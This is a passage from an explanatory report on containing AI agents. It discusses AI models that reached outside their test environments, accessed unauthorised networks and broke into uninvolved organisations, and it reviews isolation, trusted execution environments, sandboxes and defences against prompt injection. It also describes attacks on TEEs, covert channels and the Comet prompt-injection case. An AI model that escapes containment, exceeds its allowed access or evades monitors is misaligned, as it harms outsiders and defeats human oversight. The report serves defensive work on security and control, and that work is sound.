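Two of the other new practices address what led the models to reach outside their test environment. Partners should confirm that each challenge is solvable, because an agent whose target is offline tends to look for another way to finish. They should also phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", and avoid claims such as "You do not have internet access". If the isolation fails, the claim becomes false and misleads the model, while the instruction still applies. The model may not obey the instruction, so it can supplement network isolation but can't replace it.

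Anthropic also built a classifier to catch escape attempts and unexpected internet access as they happen. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. When Anthropic ran automated monitors over transcripts of recent internal evaluations, it found no case of a model breaking through the boundary of Anthropic's own test environments. It did find various misconfigurations that models had used, though none led to harm outside them. On this evidence, misconfigurations have been a more common problem at Anthropic than broken barriers. OpenAI's July incident shows that developers have to plan for both.

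### The October decisions

OpenAI paused training for two weeks in late July and announced tighter controls on 18 August. These proved insufficient on 20 September, when an agent that was not supposed to have internet access managed to send queries to a public chatbot while working on an information-search task. OpenAI said the incident "exposed a gap in our controls over network restrictions" (quoted in Kahn 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time*). It again stopped training its most advanced models until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and tested the system further.

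The September agent did less damage than the July ones, but it shows more clearly the risk of relying on blocked traffic. OpenAI had just spent weeks strengthening its restrictions under industry-wide scrutiny, and one gap remained. Anderson's requirement that a check always be invoked is hard to meet when a network offers many services and each needs its own rule.

In October both companies stopped trying to give models restricted live access in these settings. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations after finding that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites (*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, October 2026). OpenAI cut off live access during frontier model training, as Campbell (2026) reported on 23 October in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. The models now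 use a stored version of the web, according to Kitson (2026) in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*. OpenAI intends to keep the restriction until it has developed stronger security measures.

Neither decision creates an air gap in the strict sense. Kitson reports that OpenAI considers complete isolation unfeasible at present because some monitoring and testing processes still need external connections. Monitoring needs them because people outside have to see what the models are doing and be able to stop them. A data diode could carry the logs out, but the order to stop a run has to travel in. A developer could put the monitors and staff inside the boundary, but this would make the boundary larger and bring more people and equipment through it. The need for connections in testing is harder to judge from outside, since it depends on which tests need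 which services.

"Unfeasible" may therefore mean that full isolation would require OpenAI to rebuild much of how it works. Views of what is feasible can change quickly. *OpenAI odstřihla trénink AI od internetu* (Kurfürst, 2026), citing TechCrunch, notes that people at AI laboratories had until recently described cutting AI development off from the internet as almost unworkable. OpenAI then did much of this within weeks of the September incident.

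Software maintains the remaining boundary, which has some connections through it. OpenAI tested the new arrangement, patched the weaknesses it found, and accepts that more capable models may find others.

### What a stored web gives a model

A program called a crawler builds an offline copy by visiting pages on the live web and saving them. Other software then makes an index, which records where each word or topic occurs. When a model searches, its query goes to the index, and the model receives saved pages. The websites get no request from the model, so they cannot respond to it.

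An offline copy of the web keeps much of what makes the web useful for training. A model can practise choosing search terms, comparing sources and noticing when two pages contradict each other. The copy stays the same until researchers replace it, so two models that search it a month apart work with the same pages. On the live web, a difference in their answers might come from a page that had changed in between. Researchers can also remove pages before the model sees them, including any that give away the answers to a test.

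OpenAI has not described its training copy in much detail, but it sells a similar feature, called offline web search, to organisations that use ChatGPT. With this feature, ChatGPT uses "indexed and cached web content" instead of searching the live web for each request, according to OpenAI's definition, quoted by Search Engine Roundtable. In its help page *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces*, OpenAI recommends the feature for general research on public pages. It advises against it for work that needs up-to-the-minute information, guaranteed access to a particular address or evidence fit for an audit. If a page is missing from the copy, ChatGPT may fail to retrieve it or say that it can't access it.

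A training copy presumably has the same gaps. It also doesn't respond to users the way much of the live web does, which matters more for agents. A saved page can't update a shopping basket, offer other booking dates, or reject a badly written telephone number. Developers can build imitation websites for practice. But a model trained only on saved and imitation pages may perform worse on real ones, and how much worse is an open question.

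For missing pages, the help page suggests uploading the material, pasting in the text, giving another address or switching to live search where the organisation allows it. When users upload or paste material, they carry information across the boundary, as the tester did with the news article. This is fine for a company that wants convenience, but a researcher who needs to know exactly what a model has received must add every upload to the list.

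A stored copy of the web limits what a model can perceive only coarsely. It excludes whatever happened after the crawl and whatever the crawler couldn't reach, such as private mailboxes, but includes the rest unless someone filters it. If someone wrote about their diagnosis on a public blog before the crawl, the copy probably includes the post. Saved pages can also contain hidden instructions, so a model can still fall for prompt injection. However, an attacker can do much less than on the live web, because the page can't change in response to what the model does and nothing the model sends will reach the attacker as long as the system stays isolated.

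### What isolation costs

For both developers, the main drawback of isolation has been delay. In August OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards for research environments had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". The September pause then lasted almost two weeks. Testing the barriers also took a lot of computation. Kitson reports that the models OpenAI ran against them used hundreds of billions of tokens, the small units of text that language models process. Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, and some were still paused at the end of August, pending a manual review or a better classifier.

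Isolation also makes a test less realistic, so developers may learn less about how a model behaves in the conditions its users will create. Anthropic called in July for a wider discussion of how to weigh that realism against the risk. A company that trains on a stored copy of the web also bears the whole burden of a precaution that benefits everybody, and it may fall behind less careful rivals that use the live web.

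One argument for paying for isolation is that its failures harm outsiders. The organisations that Claude broke into had not agreed to take part in a test, and the two that Anthropic reached had not known they were in one. A developer that saves money on isolation passes part of the risk to people like these, who can neither see nor refuse it, whereas any delay from isolation falls on the developer, which can plan for it.

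Training without isolation also has drawbacks. OpenAI halted training twice between late July and early October, for nearly four weeks in total, each time after an escape. It spent some of that time on improvements it would have needed anyway. Still, a fair comparison weighs the drawbacks of isolation against these interruptions and against whatever a more capable model might do through the next gap in containment.

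The loss of realism is a better objection, but it applies to some tests more than others. Anthropic's capture-the-flag tests used fictional companies on private networks and needed no live internet. Models also ran without their usual safeguards in these tests, so isolation offered the most protection with the least loss of realism. Isolation is harder to justify for an agent that will work on the live web and already has its safeguards in place. For tests that require internet access, Anthropic says it will work with its partners to determine whether they can reliably detect and halt a run in which an unreleased model goes beyond its declared scope. This would replace a limit on what the model can perceive with monitoring, which works only if a person or program reacts before the damage is done.

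## Trusted execution environments and separate enforcement hardware

Anthropic's July incidents began when two companies misunderstood how some test machines were set up. Some processors can sign a statement, called an *attestation*, about the software a machine started with. This gives a remote party better evidence than a colleague's assurance. An attestation usually covers software inside a *trusted execution environment* (TEE), the processor's protected area.

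Chipmakers sell TEEs mainly to cloud customers who do not want the cloud provider to read their data. A TEE can also help restrict an AI system, but only in certain arrangements.

### From encrypted memory to released data

Suppose a hospital wants to analyse patient records on a rented server, using a program that it has already checked. With a TEE, this works roughly as follows:

1. The processor reserves memory for the program and encrypts everything the program stores there. The server's operating system, its hypervisor and its staff can see only the encrypted form.
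2. While the program loads, the processor or its firmware computes a *measurement*. This is a hash, a short fingerprint of the code that comes out differently if anyone changes the code.
3. The hospital sends a random number as a challenge. The TEE returns an attestation that contains the measurement and the challenge, signed with a key that the hospital can trace back to the chipmaker. The challenge shows that the attestation is new and not a copy of an old one.
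4. The hospital checks the signature, the firmware version and the measurement. If they match what it expects, it sends the records or the key that unlocks them.

If someone had swapped the program for one that copies the records, the measurement would not match and the hospital would send nothing. Several parties can check the same attestation without trusting one another. The alternative is to compute on data that stays encrypted throughout. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) reports that this takes one hundred to ten thousand times more computation, which rules it out for large interactive models.

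A matching measurement identifies the code but doesn't measure its quality. If the hospital missed a flaw when it checked the program, the attestation will still confirm that the flawed program is running. The attestation also describes the program only as it was at the start, and an attacker may take it over later. With an AI model, a hash of the weights can confirm which model is running, but it can't be used to predict how the model will behave.

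### Enclaves, confidential virtual machines and confidential GPUs

TEEs differ in how much software they enclose. A *process enclave*, such as Intel's SGX, protects selected parts of one application. Its trusted computing base is small because it leaves out the operating system, but developers have to divide their program into protected and unprotected parts.

A *confidential virtual machine* protects an entire virtual machine, including its operating system. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP work this way, and Arm has designed an equivalent called CCA. Existing software can usually run unchanged, which suits an AI agent that uses many tools and files. But the customer has to trust the whole operating system inside the protected area.

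Neither kind covers a graphics processor (GPU), where large models do most of their computing. A *confidential GPU* extends the protection to the GPU's own memory and to data travelling between the GPU and the main processor. NVIDIA builds a signing key into each such GPU during manufacture and never exposes it to software. Its verification service checks the reports from both processors before a workload receives any secrets. Running a model inside a TEE appears to add only modest computing time, less than 7% in earlier benchmarks.

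Adoption is still early. Forough and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of more than 600 IT leaders in which 75% said their organisations were adopting this technology, but only 18% had it in production. They also found no established framework that protects an AI agent from end to end. A TEE around the model leaves the agent's web tools, outside storage and messages to other agents at least partly unprotected.

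### A TEE does not blind the AI inside it

A TEE shields its contents from the host. If the company behind the household assistant moves the model into a TEE, the company's staff can no longer access the kitchen audio on their servers. This gives the owner privacy from the company but doesn't limit what the assistant perceives, because the model still receives every word about the diagnosis.

A confidential virtual machine can also make supervision harder, because the host cannot read the machine's memory. If an agent misbehaves inside it, the host cannot inspect the agent unless the developer has built in a way to observe it.

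To limit what an AI system perceives with a trusted execution environment (TEE), a developer has to put something other than the system in the TEE or use the TEE's attestations. The TEE can hold data that the system must not read. It can also hold the program that decides what the system may read, which stops the system from changing the decision. An attestation can show an outsider which access rules are running.

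In a kitchen, a small speech program inside the TEE could detect requests and pass only those, such as "set a timer for ten minutes", to an assistant running outside it. The assistant would never receive the rest of the conversation. This requires the microphone to send audio only to the speech program, because encrypting that program's memory does not protect a copy of the audio elsewhere. The program must also correctly separate requests from other speech, which attestation cannot verify.

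### Airlock

In *Airlock*, a design by Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (November 2026), a TEE holds both the agent's secrets and the program that supervises the agent. The design was a response to incidents like OpenAI's, in which agents escaped software isolation. It gives each agent two confidential virtual machines on the same computer. One contains the agent and its tools, and the other, the Airlock VM, contains the supervisor.

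The agent's virtual machine has no usable disk or network connection of its own. Firmware beneath both machines lets it share memory with the Airlock VM and with nothing else, and neither the agent nor the host can change this while the agent runs. Before the agent starts, the user supplies a list of network destinations, a list of files and any credentials the agent will need. The Airlock VM then handles three kinds of request:

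- When the agent wants a file, the Airlock VM checks the list and returns either the contents or a refusal.
- When the agent wants a web page, the Airlock VM checks the destination, opens the connection itself and passes the data back.
- When the agent has to log in somewhere, it sends a fake credential. The supervisor replaces it with the real one if the user has approved the service.

The owner could leave the folder with her sister's letters off the list. An agent that had taken complete control of its own virtual machine, including the operating system, would still have to request the letters from the Airlock VM, whichever tool it used.

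The Airlock VM also records file accesses and connections in an external ledger that accepts new entries but never changes old ones. A new encrypted web connection opens only after the ledger has stored its record. If an attacker later takes over the Airlock VM, the stored records survive, but records of other activity in the last few seconds before the takeover may be missing.

Abdollahi and colleagues assume that the agent, its operating system and the host may all be hostile and work together. They trust the processor, the firmware, everything inside the Airlock VM and the user's choice of rules. This is a lot to trust, especially since the Airlock VM runs a Linux kernel far larger than the operating system that Anderson thought too large to verify in 1972. But the agent can reach the kernel only through a narrow interface, so fewer of the kernel's flaws should matter. The design also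 leaves some covert channels between the agent and a cooperating host.

Airlock can fail without any attack if the user's rules are wrong. If the user's list accidentally allowed the open internet, the Airlock VM would enforce that list. Airlock therefore might not have prevented Anthropic's July incidents, but it might have exposed the mistake earlier, since a verifier can check the rules in force and the record of connections against the attestation. The rules also cover only destinations and file paths, not content, so an approved web page can still deliver hidden instructions to the agent.

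The evaluation measured speed. No commercial processor had the necessary Arm features, so the team checked the functions on an emulator and timed them on a small development board that imitates the features in software. An agent using OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol did each of 12 tasks six times in each set-up. The average task took 85.7 seconds without Airlock and 91.4 with it, an increase of 7%. Adding the outside ledger raised the average to 95.0 seconds.

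Most of that time was spent waiting for the model, which ran on OpenAI's servers. Local processing alone took 33% longer, and large transfers between the two virtual machines ran at half the baseline speed or less. The team did not check whether the agent's answers were correct or test the prototype against attacks. The case for Airlock's security is a fairly careful argument from its design, but commercial hardware or a determined attacker could expose problems that the design does not account for.

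### Guillotine and separate chips

Airlock's two virtual machines still share a processor. In *GUILLOTINE*, Mickens, Radway and Netravali (2025) propose separating the supervisor from the model in hardware. The design is intended for models that could be actively malicious and dangerous on a very large scale. It has no prototype or measurements.

The model would run on its own processor cores and the hypervisor on others. The hypervisor's memory would have no physical connection to the model's cores. This matters because one program may learn something about another from traces left in circuits they share. The direction of access would be the reverse of a TEE's. The hypervisor could pause the model, read all its memory or switch it off, while the model could see nothing of the hypervisor.

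All inputs and outputs, including those to and from the GPUs, would pass through *ports* that the hypervisor grants and monitors. If the hardware had no other connections, the list of ports would cover every channel except unintended ones. Lampson doubted that anyone could draw up a complete list of channels for an ordinary system.

Guillotine has six levels of isolation. At the standard level, the model can use its ports under the normal rules. On "probation", the hypervisor restricts its inputs or outputs. When "severed", the model has no ports but stays on for inspection. The fourth level, "offline", cuts the power and disconnects the cables. The fifth damages the cables, and the sixth destroys the installation. Seven administrators control the level. Five must agree to relax it, but three are enough to tighten it, partly in case the model manipulates some of them. If the hypervisor and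 the administrators' console lose contact, the system goes offline.

For the design to work, somebody has to manufacture new chips, prove the hypervisor's software correct and persuade governments to require the system for risky models. It also needs a detector that recognises when a model is misbehaving. Mickens and colleagues treat the detector as a black box, but include it in the trusted computing base. The detector seems the weakest part, because misbehaviour is much harder to specify than the hypervisor. The overhead of passing every GPU request through a supervisor is also unknown.

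Some separate enforcement hardware is already sold commercially. NVIDIA's BlueField-4 is a data processing unit (DPU), a separate processor that handles a server's network traffic and storage. NVIDIA says that in its Rubin platform, the DPU controls all network traffic to and from the part of the server that does the computing. The company also describes enforcing policies directly on the DPU, including rules on network and file access. Its agent safety platform combines this chip with OpenShell, the software that Airlock adapts.

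An agent that took over the server's operating system would still face a check that runs on a separate chip, the DPU. However, whoever administers the DPU can change its software and loosen its rules, so they are not fixed the way Apple's microphone disconnect is. NVIDIA describes what the hardware is designed to do, which is weaker evidence than a test with a hostile agent. Abdollahi and colleagues suggest moving the Airlock VM's work to a DPU but have not built this version.

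### Private Cloud Compute

Apple's Private Cloud Compute shows how an operator can use attestation to make its promises checkable. It handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac. Apple introduced it in 2024 on its own chips in its own data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, from June 2026, describes its extension to Google's data centres, where Google Cloud uses Intel TDX and NVIDIA's confidential GPUs.

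Before a user's device sends a request, the server must present an attestation. Converge Digest explains that the device can compare the server's measurements with a public log of Private Cloud Compute software. Apple's devices trust only software that Apple has cryptographically signed. Researchers can inspect the published programs to find out what they do.

InfoQ (2026) lists five requirements, which Apple has kept for Google's machines:

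- *Stateless computation* means that the server uses the data for the request and then keeps none of it.
- *Enforceable guarantees* means that technical measures, and not just company policy, back the promises.
- *No privileged runtime access* means that staff have no special way into a running server, even to repair a fault.
- *Non-targetability* means that an attacker cannot single out one user's requests.
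- *Verifiable transparency* means that outsiders can check that the software they inspected is the software on the servers.

Only stateless computation comes close to limiting what the model can perceive. If the server keeps nothing, a model answering a question on Tuesday cannot draw on Monday's question about a diagnosis unless the user's device sends it again. The other four mostly concern what people and other programs can learn. None of the five removes anything from the request, so the user's device still decides what the model perceives.

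Ordinary users cannot judge the measurements in the log, so they depend on researchers to examine the software behind them. Apple has extended its bug bounty, which pays people who report flaws, to the machines at Google. A company that published its software without attestation could run something else on its servers, but attestation would require Apple to put the altered software in the public log, where somebody might notice it. That is an improvement on a privacy policy, provided that the hardware signs only true statements.

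### KNOX

The EU's AI Act provides for regulatory sandboxes, controlled environments in which companies test AI systems under official supervision. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, October 2026) uses attestation to inform regulators. It aims to let a company prove how an agent behaved without handing over the model's weights.

KNOX divides the agent into a planner and an executor. The planner reads the user's request and writes an ordered list of tool calls, which goes into a manifest with the applicable laws, the permitted operating system calls and the conditions for stopping. The executor carries out the plan, and a reference monitor checks each tool call against the manifest. If α is the call that the executor proposes and e_j is the planned call at position *j*, the monitor lets α through only if

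H(α) = H(e_j),

where H is a hash. The tool, its settings and its place in the sequence must all match. Other checks can still block a call that passes.

This limits what the agent can read for each request. Suppose a user asks the agent to e-mail a summary of product reviews. The executor is allowed to fetch the reviews and send the message. If a review contains a hidden instruction to open the user's medical files, the monitor blocks any attempt to open them because that step wasn't in the plan. However, the executor has still read the hidden instruction, and the monitor also blocks sensible steps that the planner did not foresee.

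The monitor records every allowed and blocked action. To make tampering visible, it gives each record *i* a chained value

c_i = H(c_{i−1} ‖ seq_i ‖ m_i),

where seq_i is the record's number, m_i is a hash of its content and ‖ joins the parts together. Each value depends on the one before it, so deleting or changing an early record changes the final value. A hardware attestation covers that final value. Regulators in several countries can recompute the chain and compare.

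Duddu and colleagues distrust the server's operating system and hypervisor. They assume that the models come from trusted sources and that an attacker can manipulate only outside material such as web pages, so they defend against a misled agent. The monitor runs in the same confidential virtual machine as the executor, an arrangement that Airlock's designers reject. An adversarial agent that took over the virtual machine's operating system could also attack the monitor.

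The tests ran on Intel TDX and an NVIDIA H100 GPU, with three small open-weight models as executors and simulated tools that returned placeholder answers. The monitor blocked every tool call that departed from the plan and every action that should have triggered a stop. On its own, it prevented only 74 of 100 forbidden operating system calls, because it could not detect some calls made inside a tool. Adding restrictions in the operating system prevented all 100.

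Checking compliance with privacy law was less reliable, because another language model has to judge each disclosure. The judge caught every unlawful disclosure by two of the executors but only 81.8% of those by the third. It also blocked between 4% and 10% of the lawful ones. The checks together added less than 1% to the running time, not counting the overhead of the TEE.

KNOX does not directly prove that the operating system installed the restrictions for a given request. The hardware attestation covers the software that the virtual machine started with, and the signed record shows which system calls the plan permitted. Duddu and colleagues acknowledge this gap and suggest measuring the restrictions as well. Until someone does that, their claim that a regulator could use the record to confirm that the operating system enforced a ban on network access seems too strong.

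| Design | Where the access check runs | Status | What the evaluation measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airlock | In a second confidential virtual machine | Prototype on emulated hardware | Speed |
| KNOX | In the agent's confidential virtual machine | Prototype on Intel and NVIDIA hardware | Correctly blocked and allowed actions, and speed |
| Guillotine | On separate processor cores with their own memory | Proposal only | Nothing |

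### The physical attacks of 2025

Airlock and KNOX both exclude attacks by someone with physical access to the machine from their threat models. In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three such attacks on the TEEs in server processors.

| Attack | Researchers | Cost of equipment | Access needed | TEEs affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | KU Leuven, Birmingham and Durham | Under €50 | Brief or limited access to the server's motherboard | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP |
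| WireTap | Georgia Tech and Purdue | About $1,000 | Physical access to the server | Intel SGX |
| TEE.fail | Georgia Tech, Purdue and the company van Schaik | Under $1,000 | Physical access and control of the operating system's kernel | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |

The Battering RAM attack gave researchers access to memory that the processor should have protected. KU Leuven says the attack leaves no trace and that maintenance staff in a data centre could have the access it requires. The WireTap attack broke SGX's attestation, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*.

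*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) went further because its attack worked on the newest server platforms. The researchers obtained an attestation signing key from an Intel machine whose status was fully up to date. They could then run AI workloads without TEE protection and still pass NVIDIA's attestation check. In the hospital's case, every check in step 4 would succeed and the records would go to an unprotected machine. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) stresses that the attacker also has to compromise the operating system's kernel, but a dishonest operator already controls the kernel.

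Chuang and colleagues used second-hand parts that a hobbyist could buy, whereas earlier work had put the cost of comparable equipment at around $170,000. The low price undermines a common defence of TEEs, made by some companies that rely on them, that only a well-equipped laboratory could carry out such attacks.

Intel and AMD replied that they had never promised protection against these attacks. Intel (2025) said that WireTap and Battering RAM were outside the scope of its protection and that it did not plan to list them in the public register of vulnerabilities, but it recommended a memory protection mode on newer processors that helps against Battering RAM. Intel maintained this position in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD responded similarly to Battering RAM in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* and to TEE.fail in an October 2025 bulletin, and planned no mitigations for either. Chuang and colleagues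 report that Intel has also indicated that an update cannot repair the relevant part of its current processors.

Both companies had published these exclusions beforehand, which supports their position, but many customers buy TEEs precisely because they do not want to trust the operator, who has physical access to the machine. Intel now advises anyone relying on an attestation to find out how well the platform is physically protected. Some services have begun to verify that a processor is in a secure data centre, or to accept only specific processors they know are in one.

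Similarly, Apple keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in Private Cloud Compute and tracks each physical component, according to InfoQ. This makes it harder to slip in an unknown machine, but Apple still depends partly on Google to guard the machines in the ledger.

### Flaws that software can reach

In April 2026, researchers from ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, a flaw in AMD's SEV-SNP. Exploiting it requires administrator privileges on the host but, as Red Hot Cyber's *FABRICKED* (2026) notes, no physical access. Tom's Hardware reported that a malicious cloud host could use it to read a confidential virtual machine's memory and forge attestation reports.

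AMD treated this flaw differently from the physical attacks. The researchers reported it in August 2025, and AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) lists firmware fixes for server processors from November and December of that year, months before the disclosure. Attestations include the fixed firmware's version number, so a customer can refuse to release data to a server that hasn't installed the fix, without relying on the cloud company's word.

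AMD has also released fixes for another flaw, which a malicious hypervisor could use to corrupt a confidential virtual machine. It has fixed one problem that requires physical access to exploit, which AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes as outside the threat model but worth repairing as an extra precaution. A vendor may therefore repair a flaw it considers out of scope, though much seems to depend on whether firmware can fix it.

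Side channels remain a weakness. *TDXRay*, a study of Intel's TDX, showed that a host can trace patterns in a confidential virtual machine's memory use. In its bulletin on *TDXRay*, AMD describes such techniques as known, documented and out of scope for its own products, and leaves it to software developers to write programs that reveal less. Duddu and colleagues concede that a host might learn about an agent's task or model through side channels.

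### A dishonest operator and an AI without hands

A dishonest operator can open the server, attach equipment and try again after a failed attempt. This makes the 2025 attacks serious for a regulator who uses KNOX to check a company that keeps the machine on its own premises, because the company has physical access and may have a motive to forge the evidence. The attacks are also serious for users of any cloud service whose operator they distrust.

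Battering RAM requires physical access to the motherboard, which an AI system running in software does not have. When a developer uses something like Airlock to contain its own agent, the people with physical access want the limit to hold, so the attack does little to help the agent. The agent would need a person to act for it. Mickens and colleagues want tamper-evident chips and regular inspections in case a model persuades a technician to change the hardware.

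Flaws like Fabricked, which can be exploited with administrator privileges on the host, are more relevant to an AI than flaws that require physical access. An agent confined to a virtual machine does not normally have those privileges, but an agent that has escaped onto the host might gain them, and a company may give them to an agent that manages its servers. Against such an agent, prompt firmware updates matter more than physical security.

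The two cases can overlap, because a physical attack may have effects after the attacker has gone. Chuang and colleagues found that a signing key stolen from one machine let them produce false attestations on any processor. Anyone relying on attestations then needs to know which keys to reject, but they may not know a key was stolen if the attack left no trace.

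## Permissions, sandboxes and virtual machines

In Airlock, protected hardware keeps the agent away from the program that decides which files it may read. Most agents run on ordinary computers, which make such decisions in software alone. How well a software rule restricts an agent depends largely on whether it runs in the agent's own program, the operating system's kernel or a layer beneath a virtual machine. Some newer designs also choose what a model will receive before an outsider can influence the choice.

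### From a tool call to the kernel's answer

Suppose the owner asks her assistant to find the boiler warranty. The folder that holds it also holds a letter from the clinic about her diagnosis, and the assistant picks the wrong file. On a typical Linux or Mac computer, its request goes through these steps:

1. The model writes a tool call, a piece of structured text that names a tool and the path of the file. It has received nothing from the letter yet.
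2. The runtime parses this text and starts the tool. If the developers wrote a rule about paths, the runtime or the tool applies it here.
3. The tool asks the kernel to open the file, because an ordinary program cannot read the disk directly.
4. The kernel looks up the user account that the tool runs under and compares it with the permissions on the folder and the file. It also applies any extra restrictions on the program. It then returns either an error or a handle, which the tool can use to read the file.
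5. The tool passes the contents to the runtime, which adds them to the model's input. Only now has the model perceived the letter. If the kernel refused, the model receives an error message instead.

By default, the kernel's check doesn't stop the agent from opening this owner's letter. Permissions mainly keep different users apart, and the agent runs under her account, so the kernel treats its request as hers. To block the request, she has to give the agent a separate account or restrict its process, using Landlock on Linux or Seatbelt on macOS. Programs that the agent starts inherit the restriction, so a shell command can't open the letter either. A rule inside one file-reading tool doesn't cover other tools, and Li and colleagues found that a second tool allowed what the first had refused.

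The kernel normally checks permissions when a program opens a file, so a tool that already has the letter open can keep reading it after the owner withdraws access.

Pirch and colleagues compare an agent's model to a user of an operating system, its tools to system calls and its runtime to the kernel. A real kernel has privileges that ordinary programs lack, but all four agents in their case study checked file access at the same privilege level as they processed input. An attacker who takes over the code that processes input may therefore also be able to change the file check.

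### Containers and virtual machines

A *container* gives a program its own view of the file system, the network and the other running programs. If nobody has shared the documents folder with the container, an agent inside it that tries to open the clinic letter gets the error "no such file". This reveals slightly less than "permission denied", which often confirms that the file exists.

All containers on a machine share the host's kernel, so a flaw there can affect every one of them. The software that sets up containers can also fail. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes a flaw, since patched, in a component that many agent sandboxes rely on. The flaw let a specially prepared container reach the host's files.

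A virtual machine has its own kernel. Even if an agent became administrator inside it and overrode all of that kernel's rules, the letter would still be missing unless the host had shared it. To reach the host, the agent would need a flaw in the hypervisor or in something the hypervisor exposes. In *SideKernel*, Prasakis (2026) considers containers weaker than *microVMs*, which are small virtual machines with a minimal kernel. He leaves open how microVMs compare with Seatbelt because the answer depends on the kind of attacker.

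| Boundary | What happens to the request for the letter | What has to work correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Rule in the agent's program | The tool or runtime refuses | The agent's program, including every tool that can reach files |
| Kernel rule | The host's kernel returns an error | The host's kernel and the rule |
| Container | The path usually doesn't exist | The host's kernel, the container software and the list of shared folders |
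| Virtual machine | The virtual machine's own kernel finds no such file | The hypervisor and the list of shared folders |

Which folders a sandbox shares with an agent often matters more than how strongly it isolates the agent. SideKernel, the sandbox that Prasakis built for coding agents on Macs, runs the agent in a microVM but automatically shares the folder from which the user starts it. The agent can read, change or delete anything in that folder, but it can access files elsewhere only if the user gives approval outside the sandbox. Prasakis chose this design because coding agents normally work in the current folder and users expect it. However, a user who starts the agent from her documents folder gives it access to everything there, including private files such as a letter from a clinic.

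### Camera and microphone permissions

On Android and iOS, each app runs in its own sandbox and must request sound or pictures through a system service. The service checks whether the user has given that app permission to use the microphone or camera, and the system shows her a prompt the first time the app requests access. She can usually limit permission to times when the app is in use. Recent versions of Android also have switches that block the camera or microphone for all apps. An app that tries to record while a sensor is blocked gets silence or a blank picture, so it may not be able to distinguish a blocked microphone from a quiet room.

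Desktop computers have been less consistent. On macOS, apps need the user's permission to use the camera or microphone, record the screen, or open the folders where people usually keep documents. Windows has long had individual switches for apps from its store but a single switch for most traditional desktop programs, so a user can't easily let a desktop video-calling program use the microphone while denying it to a desktop assistant.

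These permissions cover everything an app does with a sensor. An assistant that is allowed to use the microphone for setting timers also receives other speech, such as a conversation about a medical diagnosis. On a Mac, an agent running in a terminal window generally uses the terminal's permissions, so it can have access that the owner granted months ago for another purpose.

Screen recording is an especially broad permission because the screen shows the contents of other apps. An agent that views the screen can read a message in an open chat window without permission to access the chat app.

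### Comet's file block

Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has a built-in agent that opens pages and clicks on the user's behalf. Like other browsers, it can also open files on the user's disk. Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, found that hidden instructions in a calendar invitation could mislead Comet into reading local files and sending their contents to an attacker. Comet's safeguards relied on the model's judgment. In one test Comet warned the user after sending the data, and in another it gave no warning.

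Zenity reported the problem in October 2025. Perplexity then changed the browser's code so that the agent can't open local file addresses on its own. The code checks each address against a rule, so the block doesn't depend on the model judging whether opening a file fits the user's wishes. In January 2026 Zenity found that the rule missed another way of writing such an address, and Perplexity fixed this the same day.

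The block works on a misled model because hidden instructions can change what the model requests but not how the code responds. If *r* is a request and *p* the policy, the code computes

check(*r*, *p*) = allow or deny.

Prompt injection gives an attacker influence over *r*. As long as the model cannot alter *p* or the code, even an attacker with complete control of the model can obtain only what *p* allows. The attacker can still misuse anything *p* allows, so the policy should permit only requests whose misuse the owner could tolerate. Comet's file block, for example, does not protect a mailbox that is open in a browser tab.

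### AirGapAgent

A rule about files applies in the same way whatever the agent is doing, but what people want to share depends on the task. For example, they may share a list of medications with a doctor's office but not with a restaurant. *AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that chooses the data for each task before it talks to anyone. The name is an analogy, since the agent is not physically isolated from networks.

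The user's data *U* is a set of labelled entries, such as a name or an allergy. She gives the agent a task *t* and a privacy directive *d*, for example to share only what the task requires. An outside party, such as a restaurant's booking system, then asks a question *q*. An ordinary agent *A* has everything in front of it when it answers:

answer = *A*_d(*q*, *t*, *U*).

Because the outsider writes *q*, it can include a false story that makes sharing private data seem reasonable. Bagdasarian and colleagues call this *context hijacking*. Their design adds a second model, the *minimizer* *M*, which selects the entries before the outsider has asked anything:

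*U*_min = *M*_d(*t*, *U*)

answer = *A*_d(*q*, *t*, *U*_min).

Nothing from the conversation flows back to the minimizer. The outsider may still fool the conversational model with a false story, but can extract no more than *U*_min. If the outsider asks for an entry that the minimizer left out, the agent can refer the question to the user.

The researchers tested the design on 20 invented user profiles with 26 entries each, and on eight tasks such as booking a table. Utility is the percentage of appropriate questions that the agent answered correctly. Privacy is the percentage of inappropriate questions for which the minimizer had removed the entry or the agent did not give the correct answer. The main comparison used multiple-choice questions about 20 of the entries and six of the tasks.

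| Model | Privacy under attack, ordinary agent | Privacy under attack, AirGapAgent | Utility without attack, ordinary agent | Utility without attack, AirGapAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | 45.2% | 96.7% | 98.9% | 88.7% |
| Gemini Pro | 37.6% | 92.0% | 74.1% | 65.5% |
| GPT-4 | 31.4% | 86.8% | 79.6% | 78.9% |
| Mistral Large | 34.8% | 90.9% | 87.1% | 83.2% |

Gemini Ultra has an advantage here because it also produced the labels for what was appropriate to share, which the researchers checked by hand. Its results were weaker on the full set of entries and tasks with open-ended questions, where AirGapAgent's privacy under attack was about 84%.

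Privacy depends heavily on how specifically the user describes the task. When the minimizer was given only the general area, such as health, average privacy without an attack fell from 96.8% to 68.6%. The design also relies on the user's data being trustworthy. That is reasonable for short profile entries but not for a mailbox, where other people write most of the text and could hide instructions for the minimizer. The minimizer itself reads all of the data, so the perception limit applies only to the model that communicates with outsiders.

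### CaMeL

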